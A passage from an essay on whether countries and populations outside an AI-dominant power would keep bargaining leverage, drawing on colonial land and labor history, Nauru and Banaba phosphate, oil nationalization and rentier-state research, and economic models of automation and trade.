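South Africa broadly supports the narrower version. White settlers wanted land, and the Natives Land Act of 1913 limited African landownership to about 7 percent of the country. But farmers and mine owners also wanted African workers. The government taxed African households in cash so that men would have to earn wages, and pass laws controlled where they could live and work. Taking the land also helped to supply labor, because a family with enough land had less reason to send anyone to work in the mines.

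Employers did not treat these workers generously just because they needed them. In 1946 more than 60,000 African gold miners struck for higher pay, and the police broke the strike within a week. By the 1970s industry depended on semi-skilled African workers who were harder to replace, and the government legalized their unions in 1979. Their strikes were one of several pressures that led the government to negotiate with the African National Congress a decade later.

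Another possible reason South Africa's settlers kept the African majority as workers is that they had no way to remove it. Africans outnumbered whites by at least three to one, while disease and war had left the native peoples of North America and Australia as small minorities.

The cattle country of northern Australia is a better test because the demand for labor changed there while the people and the place stayed the same. The cattle stations relied on Aboriginal stockmen, whose families lived on the stations, often on their ancestral land. Many owners paid the stockmen little beyond rations. In 1966 an arbitration commission ruled that the stockmen must receive equal wages from the end of 1968. Owners were already turning to fences, trucks and helicopters, and over the next few years they dismissed many stockmen and pushed many families off the stations. Historians disagree about how much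 the wage ruling contributed and how much the machines did, but either way the owners had found something cheaper than Aboriginal labor and had no other reason to let the families stay.

One Aboriginal group, the Gurindji, walked off the Wave Hill cattle station in 1966. They campaigned for years with the support of unions and sympathizers in the cities, and in 1975 the government gave them a lease over part of their land, even though the cattle industry needed their labor less and less. By then Aboriginal Australians could also vote in national elections. A population outside an AI-dominant power would have no vote there and no union support, and at best some sympathizers.

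Even people whose labor nobody wanted could sometimes be paid for their land. The United States ratified more than 360 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1871, and many of them were purchases. In 1783 George Washington recommended buying the land, partly because driving the owners off by force would cost more. The smallest-cost rule thus capped the price at about the cost of a frontier war.

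Washington's successors also found that they did not need a whole nation's agreement. In 1835, at New Echota in Georgia, a small group of Cherokee signed away the nation's remaining land in the Southeast for $5 million. The elected Cherokee government had not authorized them, and thousands of Cherokee signed petitions against the treaty. The Senate ratified it anyway, with one vote to spare. Troops rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 people died in the camps or on the journey west. The Cherokee were about as united as any government could ask its people to be, but this did not protect them because the United States could choose whose signatures to accept.

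### Phosphate from Nauru and Banaba

In 1900 prospectors found rich deposits of phosphate, which farmers use as fertilizer, on two small islands in the central Pacific, Nauru and Banaba (which the British called Ocean Island). The mining companies brought most of their laborers from China and other Pacific islands, so they needed very little from the islanders except their land.

*Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1989), the application with which Nauru sued Australia at the International Court of Justice, gives Nauru's account of events. Germany annexed the island in 1888 and granted a mining concession, which it renewed in 1905 for 94 years. An Anglo-German company started digging in 1907 and paid landowners a royalty of about a halfpenny a ton. Australian troops occupied Nauru in 1914. Australia then wanted to annex the island for its phosphate, but the peace conference at Versailles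 made it a mandate, a territory that the governing power had to run for the benefit of its inhabitants.

In 1919, Australia, Britain and New Zealand agreed on how to share the deposits. They bought out the company for £3.5 million and gave the mining to a board, the British Phosphate Commissioners. The three countries could buy the phosphate first, for no more than the cost of mining and administration, and the commissioners charged the market price only for the surplus. Britain took little of its share, and about two-thirds of the phosphate went to Australia. Most of the benefit went to Australian and New Zealand farmers as cheap fertilizer, which left very little profit for Nauruans to claim a share of.

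During the Second World War, Japan occupied Nauru and deported more than two-thirds of the Nauruans to Truk, in Micronesia. By 1945 disease and harsh working conditions had reduced their numbers by almost a third. Australia returned after the war under a United Nations trusteeship that committed it to lead the territory toward self-government, and Nauruan leaders made good use of this commitment. They turned down an offer to resettle everyone on an island off Queensland, because Nauruans would have become Australians and ceased to be a nation. In 1967 they agreed to buy the mining business for A$21 million, and Nauru became independent the next year.

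The new government sold phosphate at world prices, and for a time Nauru was one of the richest countries per person. The government put much of the money into a trust and lost most of it through bad investments and overspending. In 1989, Nauru sued Australia for the cost of restoring the land that the commissioners had mined before independence. In 1992, the judges rejected most of Australia's arguments that they could not hear the case, but they threw out a claim to some of the commissioners' overseas assets because Nauru had raised it too late, according to *Nauru v Australia*, an encyclopedia article.

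Australia and Nauru settled before the court could decide who was responsible. PacLII's *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993) sets the total at A$107 million. Australia paid A$57 million within about a year and promised the other A$50 million in installments over twenty years, adjusted for inflation. It accepted no responsibility for the damage. Nauru gave up all further claims against Australia, Britain and New Zealand, and the International Court of Justice (1993) closed the case that September.

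The Banabans did much worse. In 1900 an agent of the mining company persuaded some of them to sign over the phosphate for 999 years at £50 a year. In 1928, after the commissioners had replaced the company, the islanders refused to lease more land at the price offered. The British resident commissioner, Arthur Grimble, warned them in writing that the government would take the land if they did not sign, and when they still refused, it did. The islanders were fairly united, and Australian farmers badly wanted their phosphate, but a few hundred unarmed people with no foreign allies had no way to deter the government. According to *Banabans win*, a press report from the 1970s, the government also let the islanders agree to a disadvantageous royalty without advice, which a judge later said "could not possibly be called good government."

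Japan moved most of the Banabans off the island during the war, and the British did not take them home afterward. Instead, in 1945 the colonial administration sent them to Rabi, an island in Fiji that it had bought in 1942 with the Banabans' own phosphate royalties. *Banabans fail*, a report on their later court case, attributes the resettlement to the damage the Japanese had done to Banaba, while *Banabans win* blames the mining. Despite the damage, the commissioners returned and mined the island until the phosphate ran out in 1979. Britain used similar methods to remove the people of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, and make room for an American military base.

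In the 1970s the Banabans brought two suits in London, one over the failure to replant the mined land and one over royalties. The Economist's *Banaba* (1976) put the royalty claim at £21 million and called the affair "one of the nastier skeletons in Britain's colonial cupboards." The judge, Robert Megarry, criticized the government but held that its duty to the Banabans was political and could not be enforced by a court. The replanting suit succeeded in principle but brought in very little money. After the judgment the three governments proposed a fund of A$10 million, according to a statement to the court in *Rotan Tito and Others v. Waddell and Others*. The money would come from the commissioners' reserves, and the yearly income would go to the Rabi Council of Leaders.

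The same commissioners mined the same mineral for the same farmers on both islands, so the islands' legal positions probably explain much of the difference. Nauruans could hold Australia to promises it had made to the League of Nations and the UN, and after 1968 they had a state that could sue. Banaba was part of a British colony that depended largely on the island's phosphate revenue and opposed its separation. The comparison is imperfect because Nauru is more than three times as large and had more people. But it suggests that international recognition can bring substantial payments, even if late, to people who cannot defend a mine.

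Ordinary islanders had little control over the money on either island. Nauruans could vote, but their governments kept much of the trust's business secret from them. On Rabi the dispute continues, and an activist recently had to go to court to get the audit records of a Banaban trust fund, according to the Fiji Sun's *Activist wins court order for release of Banaban Trust Fund audit records*.

### How governments took control of their oil

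Oil-producing countries started with terms not much better than Nauru's. In the first half of the twentieth century, governments in the Middle East and elsewhere granted foreign companies the right to drill across enormous areas for decades in return for modest royalties. Seven large companies dominated the trade. Andersen and Ross (2014) explain in *The Big Oil Change* that these firms controlled nearly all the shipping and marketing as well as the wells. They could therefore set the prices at which one subsidiary sold to another and keep most of the profits out of the host government's reach.

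In 1951 Mohammad Mossadegh's government in Iran nationalized the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The big oil companies refused to handle Iranian oil and pumped more in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Customers hardly noticed, but Iran lost most of its oil income. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Mossadegh, and a group of foreign companies then ran the industry and gave Iran half of the profits. Iran's oil had been easy for foreign powers both to replace and to take back.

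Twenty years later the same step succeeded almost everywhere. By then, according to Andersen and Ross, demand had grown faster than new discoveries, and exporters were coordinating through the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which five of them had founded in 1960. Almost all the oil exporters in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, and the seizures peaked between 1973 and 1976. Governments reluctant to go that far still got much better contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

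By 1973 oil had become harder to replace. In 1951 the companies could raise production in three other countries, but by 1973 almost no producer had oil to spare, and the price roughly quadrupled when Arab exporters imposed an embargo that year. Oil fields had also become harder to seize. American officials discussed taking Gulf fields by force in 1973, but a 1975 study for Congress was pessimistic. The invaders would have to capture the wells and terminals intact, guard them for years, and run them without the owners' help, while also contending with the Soviet Union.

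Robots would make an oil field, like a mine, cheaper to hold, and an AI-dominant power would face no rival comparable to the Soviet Union. It would have less of an advantage in capturing the wells intact, because a government that expects an invasion can wire them with explosives.

### Coal miners and oil workers

Governments that nationalized their oil took the profits from foreign companies, but this did not necessarily give citizens leverage over their governments. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, argues that such leverage depends partly on how people extract fuel. In his account, coal gave workers an unusual kind of power, oil gave them less, and this helped shape modern democracy.

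Coal needed many workers. Miners dug it underground, where managers could seldom watch them, and others loaded it onto trains and barges and shoveled it into boilers. Because huge amounts of energy moved along a few routes, a strike at the mines, railways or docks could cut off the supply. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. In 1890, a strike by some 260,000 people in England and Wales threatened to leave northern factories without fuel. Mitchell argues that the threat of such strikes pushed industrialists and their political allies toward accepting universal suffrage and welfare programs.

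Oil rises to the surface under its own pressure, so producing it takes fewer workers than mining coal, and they work above ground in sight of managers. Pipelines and pumps do much of the work that railwaymen do for coal. Tankers weaken strikers further, because if workers stop production in one country, a company can send its ships to another. Mitchell compares the coal trade to a tree, with branches at each end and a single trunk that strikers can block, and the oil trade to an electrical grid, where the flow can take another path. He adds that American planners after the Second World War promoted Western Europe's switch from coal to oil partly to weaken its miners.

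Oil workers did try to use their position. In 1948 strikers in Iraq shut down K3, a pumping station where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided in two, and posted guards to stop gasoline from leaving. They held it for about two weeks, until the company surrounded them with machine guns and armored cars and cut off their food. They set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but the police trapped them at Fallujah. In Saudi Arabia, where the American company Aramco housed its workers by race, a strike in 1953 brought martial law and promises of reform. When Aramco and the government broke the promises, the workers called a general strike in 1956 and demanded a constitution and the right to form unions and parties. Aramco's security department identified the leaders for the Saudi authorities, who imprisoned or deported them.

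These strikes failed mainly because governments and companies were willing to use force. Coal owners had used plenty of force too, so the failures alone do not prove that oil was different. In a major counterexample, Iranian oil workers stopped most of their country's production in late 1978, which deprived the shah of his main income and helped to bring him down within months. A small workforce can be very powerful if the government depends on its output and nobody can quickly replace the workers. Still, Mitchell seems right about the more general point that the fewer people a fuel needs, the fewer have any chance to stop it. Full automation would take this a step further, since a field that runs itself has no workers who could strike.

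### Whether oil income weakens citizens' hold on rulers

A ruler who lives on oil money may also depend less on his citizens' taxes. Political scientists call such a country a "rentier state" because its government lives on rents, meaning income well above the cost of production, which it receives largely from foreigners. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ran one of the first careful statistical tests of this idea, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He proposed three ways oil might hinder democracy. Rulers could use oil money to keep taxes low and reward supporters, so that people demanded less of a say. They could also spend more on police and soldiers. Finally, oil could bring growth without the education and new kinds of work that tend to produce democracy.

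Ross measured each country's fuel exports as a share of its economy and rated its government on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully democratic. He allowed for income, religion, past government and several other factors. Countries that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than they otherwise would have, and countries equally dependent on other minerals scored about 2.1 points lower. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because growing crops takes many workers and most of the income goes to private farmers and traders. The estimated drop was also larger in poor countries than in rich ones.

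The study had a weakness, which Ross reported in a footnote. The effect of oil was no longer statistically significant in a "fixed effects" model, which essentially compares each country with itself over time. Such models are the usual way to account for lasting differences between countries that no list of factors fully captures.

In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this point as the basis for a much larger challenge. They examined how democracy changed within each of 163 countries as its resource income rose and fell, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no sign that oil held democracy back. Of 53 countries that relied heavily on resources, only 8 became less democratic as resource income grew, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

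Andersen and Ross replied in 2014, using the same data and raising two objections. First, most of the world was becoming more democratic after the 1970s, so oil countries should be compared with countries that had no oil, which moved further and faster toward democracy. Second, Haber and Menaldo had combined about 175 years in which governments seldom got most of the oil profits with about 30 years in which they did. Andersen and Ross therefore allowed the estimated effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980, when the nationalizations had taken place. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so more than twice as often as those with it.

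This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's main models, a large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score by only one point out of 100 over five years. Moving the break from 1980 to 1984 increases the drop to 4.7 points. Because the estimate is so sensitive to the choice of year, it is better evidence that oil does harm than of how much harm it does. Andersen and Ross also concede that they cannot prove nationalization caused the change, because they lack reliable data on when each government took control.

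Other scholars are unpersuaded. Brooks and Kurtz write in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development* that the field may be further from a consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. Schmoll and Swenson agree in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that there is no consensus on whether a general curse exists, but they see substantial evidence for the more limited claim that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian governments already in power. Guyana held competitive elections before its recent oil boom, and Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

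The most useful recent evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 producers from ten years before their output peaked to twenty years after. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with those of the other oil producers in the sample. Afterward the scores began to rise, and fifteen years later they were about nine points higher on a 100-point scale than that trend would predict. The gain was about 13 points for countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and pro-democracy protests became more common, while state violence did not increase. Rulers who lost their oil money apparently had to be more responsive to their citizens. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that there could be another cause, but it would have had to occur at different times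 in different countries, just as each one's oil production began to decline.

If a country supplies an AI-dominant power with ore or energy, its strong bargaining position abroad could weaken its people's position at home. The power's payments would let the government do without its people's taxes. If the government had robots too, it could also do without their labor, a prospect that some writers on AI call the "intelligence curse." People can still live comfortably under such a government. Kuwait's government gives its citizens well-paid public jobs and free health care, and collects no income tax from them. But when the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years in May 2024, Kuwaitis could not withhold income tax in protest.

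## What economic theory says about foreign trade and customers after automation

Countries without oil or ore can still be customers. Governments often bargain with access to their markets, and the American companies that lead in AI make a large part of their sales abroad. But an AI-dominant power would need foreign customers only if it wanted something they could offer in return, or if it needed their money to cover costs it could not easily cover at home. Economic theory suggests that both needs would shrink as automation spreads, and that foreigners could still gain from trade long after it had stopped mattering to the power.

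### Hobson and the search for markets

In *Imperialism, A Study* (1902), the English economist J. A. Hobson argued that the industrial countries had recently annexed so much of the tropics because their factories could make more than they could profitably sell at home. Workers were too poor to buy the goods, and the rich could not spend all they earned. The rich invested the rest in more factories, which made the glut worse. When firms merged into trusts and limited their output, the owners had even larger profits and fewer places at home to invest them, so they pressed their governments to secure markets and investments abroad. Hobson drew mainly on the British Empire, but he also cited the United States, whose manufactured exports rose from £31 million in 1890 to £88 million in 1900, and which took Hawaii and the Philippines in the same decade.

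Hobson did not think that industry made this expansion necessary. "Whatever is produced in England can be consumed in England," he wrote, provided people had the income to buy it. He wanted higher wages and taxes on unearned income, and pointed out that more than a quarter of the people in English towns were too poor to stay physically fit. He also thought the new colonies were bad customers, since Britain's most profitable trade was with its industrial rivals. Later historians challenged his theory by pointing out that most of the money Britons invested overseas before 1914 went to the United States, Latin America and the settler colonies, and little to the parts of Africa that Britain had just annexed.

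Automation could bring back Hobson's glut in a more extreme form. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy and that about 60 percent of national income goes to workers. If machines did the work and households lost their wages, companies would lose most of their customers.

An AI-dominant power could replace those customers with demand at home. It could tax the owners of the machines and give the money to its citizens, which is Hobson's remedy. It could also invest. Hobson doubted that investment could absorb the savings of the rich for long, since he thought capital was useful only if people eventually consumed what it made. But an automated economy could spend enormous sums on power stations, data centers, robots and weapons before it had no use for more. *Redistributive Policies for the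 Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a future in which a booming and "increasingly self-contained" AI economy grows beside a stagnant human one.

Whether an AI-dominant power would need foreign customers depends mostly on whether it wants anything from them in return. Foreign buyers can pay only with their own goods and services, with assets such as land, or with a promise to pay later. If the power wanted none of these, selling them its surplus products would amount to giving the products away, which it could do at home.

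### Comparative advantage

The usual reason to expect that it would is comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, as long as it isn't better by the same margin at everything. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the rich country starts out ahead in both shirts and food, and machines then take over its shirt factories:

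| | Shirts per day | Baskets of food per day | Shirts given up for each basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country, before automation | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Rich country, after automation | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Poor country | 6 | 2 | 3 |

Before automation, the rich country gives up one shirt for each basket of food it grows, while the poor country gives up three. Both gain if the rich country grows food and the poor country makes shirts, at any price between one and three shirts a basket. At a price of 1.5 shirts, a worker in the poor country can make six shirts and trade them for four baskets of food, twice what she could grow in the same time. The rich country gets 1.5 shirts for each basket it sells, instead of the one shirt it could have made itself.

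After automation, the rich country must give up 2.5 shirts to produce a basket of food, so it won't sell one for less. The worker can trade her six shirts for at most 2.4 baskets, which is still more than the two she could grow herself. But if her family needs three baskets a day to live, it had enough before automation and does not have enough now. Comparative advantage guarantees that she does at least as well as she would without trade, but it doesn't guarantee that she will have enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people in her position to horses, which still have some uses but are far fewer than before the car.

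Land can make things worse for her. Suppose the rich country could earn the equivalent of 50 baskets a day by putting solar panels on the plot where she lives. If she owns the plot and the rich country respects her ownership, she can charge a high rent and stop making shirts. If she is a tenant, her landlord gets the rent and has good reason to evict her. And if the rich country doesn't respect foreigners' property, it will compare the 50 baskets with the cost of driving her off. Its profit on her shirts is far too small to affect that decision.

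### Hirschman and the power to stop trading

Who gains from the trade depends on the relative size of the two economies. If automation makes the rich country's economy many times larger than the poor one's, the rich country will have to make most of its own shirts, because the poor country can't supply enough. The price then settles at the rich country's cost of making them, 2.5 shirts a basket. Imported shirts cost the rich country as much as homemade ones, so it gains nothing from the trade. The poor country gets the entire benefit, 0.4 baskets per worker per day.

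That raises the poor country's income but leaves it with very little leverage, because the rich country could stop trading and lose nothing, while the worker would lose a sixth of her income.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* that trade gives a state influence over its partners because it can threaten to stop trading with them. The threat is stronger the more the partner gains from the trade and the harder it would be for the partner to find other buyers and suppliers. A state that wants influence may therefore benefit from trading with small, poor countries, even on terms that are generous to them. Nazi Germany did this in southeastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's.

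In 1978 Hirschman criticized his earlier work for treating this kind of dependence as too stable. A small country thinks about its powerful neighbor constantly and may accept heavy losses to get free, while the neighbor has many other concerns. This difference has probably helped many small countries. It would help them less against an AI-dominant power, which could assign thousands of AI analysts to each of them.

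### Three models of automation

Economists have built more detailed models of what automation would do to poorer countries. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, start with a country that exports raw materials. The rest of the world combines those materials with its skilled labor, and world output is

*Y = L^γ × N^(1−γ)*

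where *L* is skilled labor, *N* is natural resources, and *γ* is the share of income that goes to labor. The exporting country receives the remaining share, 1 − *γ*. An invention that saves on raw materials raises *γ*. This makes the world richer, because scarce materials hold back production less, but the exporter now gets a smaller share of the larger total. With *L* at 1 and *N* at 0.5, for example, raising *γ* from 0.8 to 0.9 increases world output by 7 percent and cuts the exporter's income by 46 percent. Only if its materials had been extremely scarce would the exporter come out ahead.

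The same reasoning applies to a country that exports the products of cheap labor. In Korinek and Stiglitz's example, a country sells textiles and buys food, and a fall in textile prices could push its unskilled workers below subsistence.

Wages may recover in the long run, because people build more machines as machines become more productive, and this raises demand for workers. That recovery is assured only if machines and workers are the only inputs and the return that investors require stays the same. If production also needs something scarce, such as land or minerals, its owners may capture the gains and leave workers worse off. In the extreme case, where machines can fully replace workers, the cost of a machine sets the wage, and all the gains from rising productivity go to the owners of natural resources. A country with the right minerals could therefore become very rich while a neighbor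 with only workers became poorer. Which minerals a country had would matter a great deal, since AI might reduce the need for some and increase the need for others.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, reaches a pessimistic result for poor countries using a model without natural resources. The model has two countries that differ only in general productivity, which makes one 15 times richer per person than the other. Both use workers, ordinary capital, and "robots", which include software. Robots can easily replace workers, and the productivity of robots then doubles in both countries.

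The rich country gains far more than the poor one. Its wages are higher, so it has already replaced more workers with robots, and each improvement in robots affects a larger part of its economy. In the version of the model where robots replace workers most easily, its output per person eventually rises by about 39 percent. Savers in the poor country lend their money to the rich one, where returns are higher, so the poor country's output falls for a time. Wages fall in both countries and take longer to recover in the poor one. Alonso and colleagues then separate skilled from unskilled workers and assume that robots replace only the unskilled. In that case, the price of the poor country's exports falls, and its output may never return to its old level.

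People in the poor country who lent money abroad do gain, because they collect interest on the rich country's robots. Outsiders could share in an AI-dominant power's wealth in the same way, but only as long as the power let them. The robots would be on its territory and under its laws, so it could freeze the investments, much as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

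The IMF model assumes that workers remain essential in both countries. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) drops that assumption. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do every kind of useful work with enough compute, including physical work done by computer-controlled machines. It also assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit and that markets are competitive.

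Restrepo divides work into two kinds. An economy can't keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and food or keeping order. It can keep growing with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, which might include crafts and hospitality. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, because the number of people is limited and an economy that relied on them for any part of it would stop growing. From then on, people are worth the compute they save:

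*wage = A × compute needed to do the same work*

where *A* is the extra output that one more unit of compute yields. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than this, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

Wages therefore stay above zero but stop rising while the economy keeps growing, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. Even at 10^18 each, eight billion brains would total only about 10^28. Nearly all income would go to the owners of the compute.

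If compute and human skill were the only scarce inputs, workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails once production needs land or other limited resources, because workers in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds in a footnote that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that people own the land just as they own their labor. But some people own a lot of land and others own none, and an outside population's ownership is secure only if the dominant power respects it.

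Other writers disagree about what would happen to wages. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people could still have well-paid work, because compute would be scarce and its owners would reserve it for the most valuable tasks. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that although wages have risen under automation for two centuries, they may not keep rising.

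This dispute matters a great deal for how people would live, but much less for their leverage. Even if Smith is right and foreigners earn excellent wages, an economy like the one Restrepo describes would lose only a tiny share of its output if they all went on strike. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that after AGI "we would not be missed."

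During the transition to full automation, however, Restrepo shows that if algorithms improve unevenly, people whose tasks machines cannot yet do may earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly once machines can do those tasks. Some foreigners could therefore have more leverage shortly before full automation than they have ever had.

### How much American AI companies sell abroad

The United States is still far from the world Restrepo describes, and its largest technology companies still rely on foreign customers. Microsoft made about 49 percent of its sales outside the United States in the year to June 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about 51 percent of its sales abroad in 2024, and Amazon made about 31 percent, including retail sales. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, billed about 53 percent of its sales to foreign addresses in the year to January 2025, though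 a billing address doesn't always show where the chips ended up.

Foreign sales matter especially for AI because training a model costs the same however many people use it. Today's foreign customers help pay for the next model, and a company that lost half its revenue would have trouble keeping up with its competitors.

Foreign customers would probably not stay valuable. The combined foreign sales of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon came to a little over $500 billion, which is less than 2 percent of American economic output. A government that considered AI vital to its security could replace the portion of that revenue that funds research. It would also have less reason to worry about competitors once it was well ahead of them. And foreign customers can threaten to buy elsewhere only while another country sells something nearly as good, which no other country would do if one power were dominant.

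*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) suggests that very large productivity gains from AI could also lead governments to care less about maximizing economic surplus, including the ordinary gains from trade, and more about securing supplies. A country that is becoming much richer every year can afford to pay extra for something made at home.

### What the European Union has won with its market

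The European Union (EU) has about 450 million fairly rich consumers, and it has used access to them to set rules for foreign companies. Companies often follow those rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". When the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. Even one member state can sometimes win concessions. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

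The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that sells AI systems in Europe, wherever it is based. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, along with a voluntary code that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, but Meta refused.

Sellers can withhold things too. In 2024 Meta kept some of its new models out of the EU, citing uncertainty over regulation, and Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until the following spring. Neither decision did Europe much harm, since people could easily manage without the products. But if European hospitals, banks and armies ran on American AI, the EU would lose far more from a cutoff than the American companies would, which is the position Bulgaria was in with Germany.

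A government can also take its companies' side. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A month later the EU accepted a 15 percent American tariff on most of its exports without retaliating, though it kept its digital laws. European officials admitted that they had considered American military support as well as trade. Even with a market of 450 million people, the EU did not get equal terms from an ally it depended on for defense.

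Europe's success has mostly been in shaping products that Europeans buy. It has gained little ownership of the leading AI companies. Its rules also don't show whether a market could restrain a foreign power's military, because the AI Act exempts military and national security uses, as EU governments wanted.

### States that no longer need people

Two works from 2025 argue more broadly that governments serve people largely because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues write that a modern state depends on its citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who apply its laws. These people can refuse orders, and a government that harms too many of them risks a coup or an uprising. Even dictators need people to staff the security services. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has done much to keep states aligned with what people want, perhaps more than elections have.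 They also say the need to educate people helped move South Korea and Taiwan toward democracy.

AI could remove each way a state depends on its people. A state could tax the profits of AI companies, use machines to watch and police the population, and let software draft and interpret its laws. This could happen without anyone planning it, because a government that kept people in these jobs might fall behind its rivals, and each replacement could look like a sensible way to save money. People might live well for a long time while their influence declined, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that machines used more profitably.

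*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) bases a similar argument on the resource curse. In its scenario, AI replaces employees from the bottom of organizations upward until even exceptional talent is obsolete. Capital, resources and control over AI then become far more important than people, and powerful states and companies lose their reason to care about everyone else. In an earlier version, Drago compares AGI to coal or oil, because only very rich organizations can develop it and a few of them will control it. Oil is the better comparison if Mitchell is right that coal gave miners power because it needed so many of them.

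Both works are mostly about citizens, but people in other countries would be worse off than citizens because they have no vote in the stronger country. Some of them have relied on sympathetic voters there, who will be less able to help if they lose their own influence.

One reply is that this would take a long time. Electric motors took about forty years to transform American factories because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will also spread slowly, because organizations and laws change slowly even when technology changes quickly. If they are right, people would have time to protect their position.

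Slow adoption would help outsiders only if it slowed the dominant power as well. If AI spreads quickly in one country and slowly elsewhere, the gap between them widens. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, expect rich countries to keep gaining more from AI than poor ones, even if poor countries improve their preparedness and their access to data and technology. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, stress that poorer countries need people who can learn and adapt new technology, not just access to it.

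*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios on different grounds, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. The criticism is fair, because mass unemployment could slow AI progress by causing unrest, bankruptcies or a political backlash, though a country that had already automated its police would be better able to continue despite these problems.

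The best reply is probably that institutions can outlast the needs that created them. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich countries spend about 8 percent of their output on public pensions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Once people have rights, courts and votes, they can defend them even if nobody needs their labor.

Rich countries support their own pensioners much more generously than they support people abroad. They give only about 0.3 percent of their national income in foreign aid, and aid recipients, unlike pensioners, don't vote in the countries that pay them. In 2025 a new American government closed the country's main aid agency within about six months of taking office.

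A dominant power might be able to keep people in other countries comfortable with a small share of its output. Paying everyone on earth $20 a day would cost about $58 trillion a year, roughly half of what the world now produces. If automation made the world economy a hundred times larger, the same payment would take about half a percent of it. But the recipients would depend on the dominant power's goodwill and could do little if it stopped paying.

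### Promises from a power that is growing stronger

Outsiders could try to bargain now, while their markets still matter, for good treatment later. But a power that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honor today's bargain. Suppose foreign customers could extract 40 a year from it today but only 5 a year in ten years, and it promises to pay 40 forever. After ten years it could save 35 a year by breaking the promise, and no court or army could force it to keep paying 40. The customers can foresee this, so the promise is worth little to them beyond the first ten years.

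The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 how such a commitment problem can cause wars. Two states may both prefer a settlement to fighting, but the one that is getting weaker knows the other will demand better terms later, so it may attack while it still has a chance. A country that expected to be helpless against an AI-dominant power in five years would have a similar reason to act early, and so would a rival government that saw itself falling behind.

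Hong Kong is an example of a bargain that weakened as one side grew. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own legal system and freedoms for fifty years after the handover in 1997. At the handover, Hong Kong's economy was about 18 percent as large as mainland China's, and it was a vital source of foreign capital and expertise. By 2020 the figure was below 3 percent. That year Beijing imposed a national security law under which the authorities have imprisoned many opposition politicians and activists. The immediate cause of the law was the mass protests of 2019, and China denies that it broke its promise. Hong Kong was still useful to China for raising money, but a crackdown in 1997 would have put far more of China's economy at risk.

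Reputation can make a promise more credible, since a state that cheats one country will find it harder to make deals with others. That restrains a power only as long as it wants more deals. Outsiders would do better to get things that are hard to take back than to rely on promises. Examples include payment in advance, or data centers and chips on their own territory, although the seller might be able to disable the chips remotely or withhold replacements.

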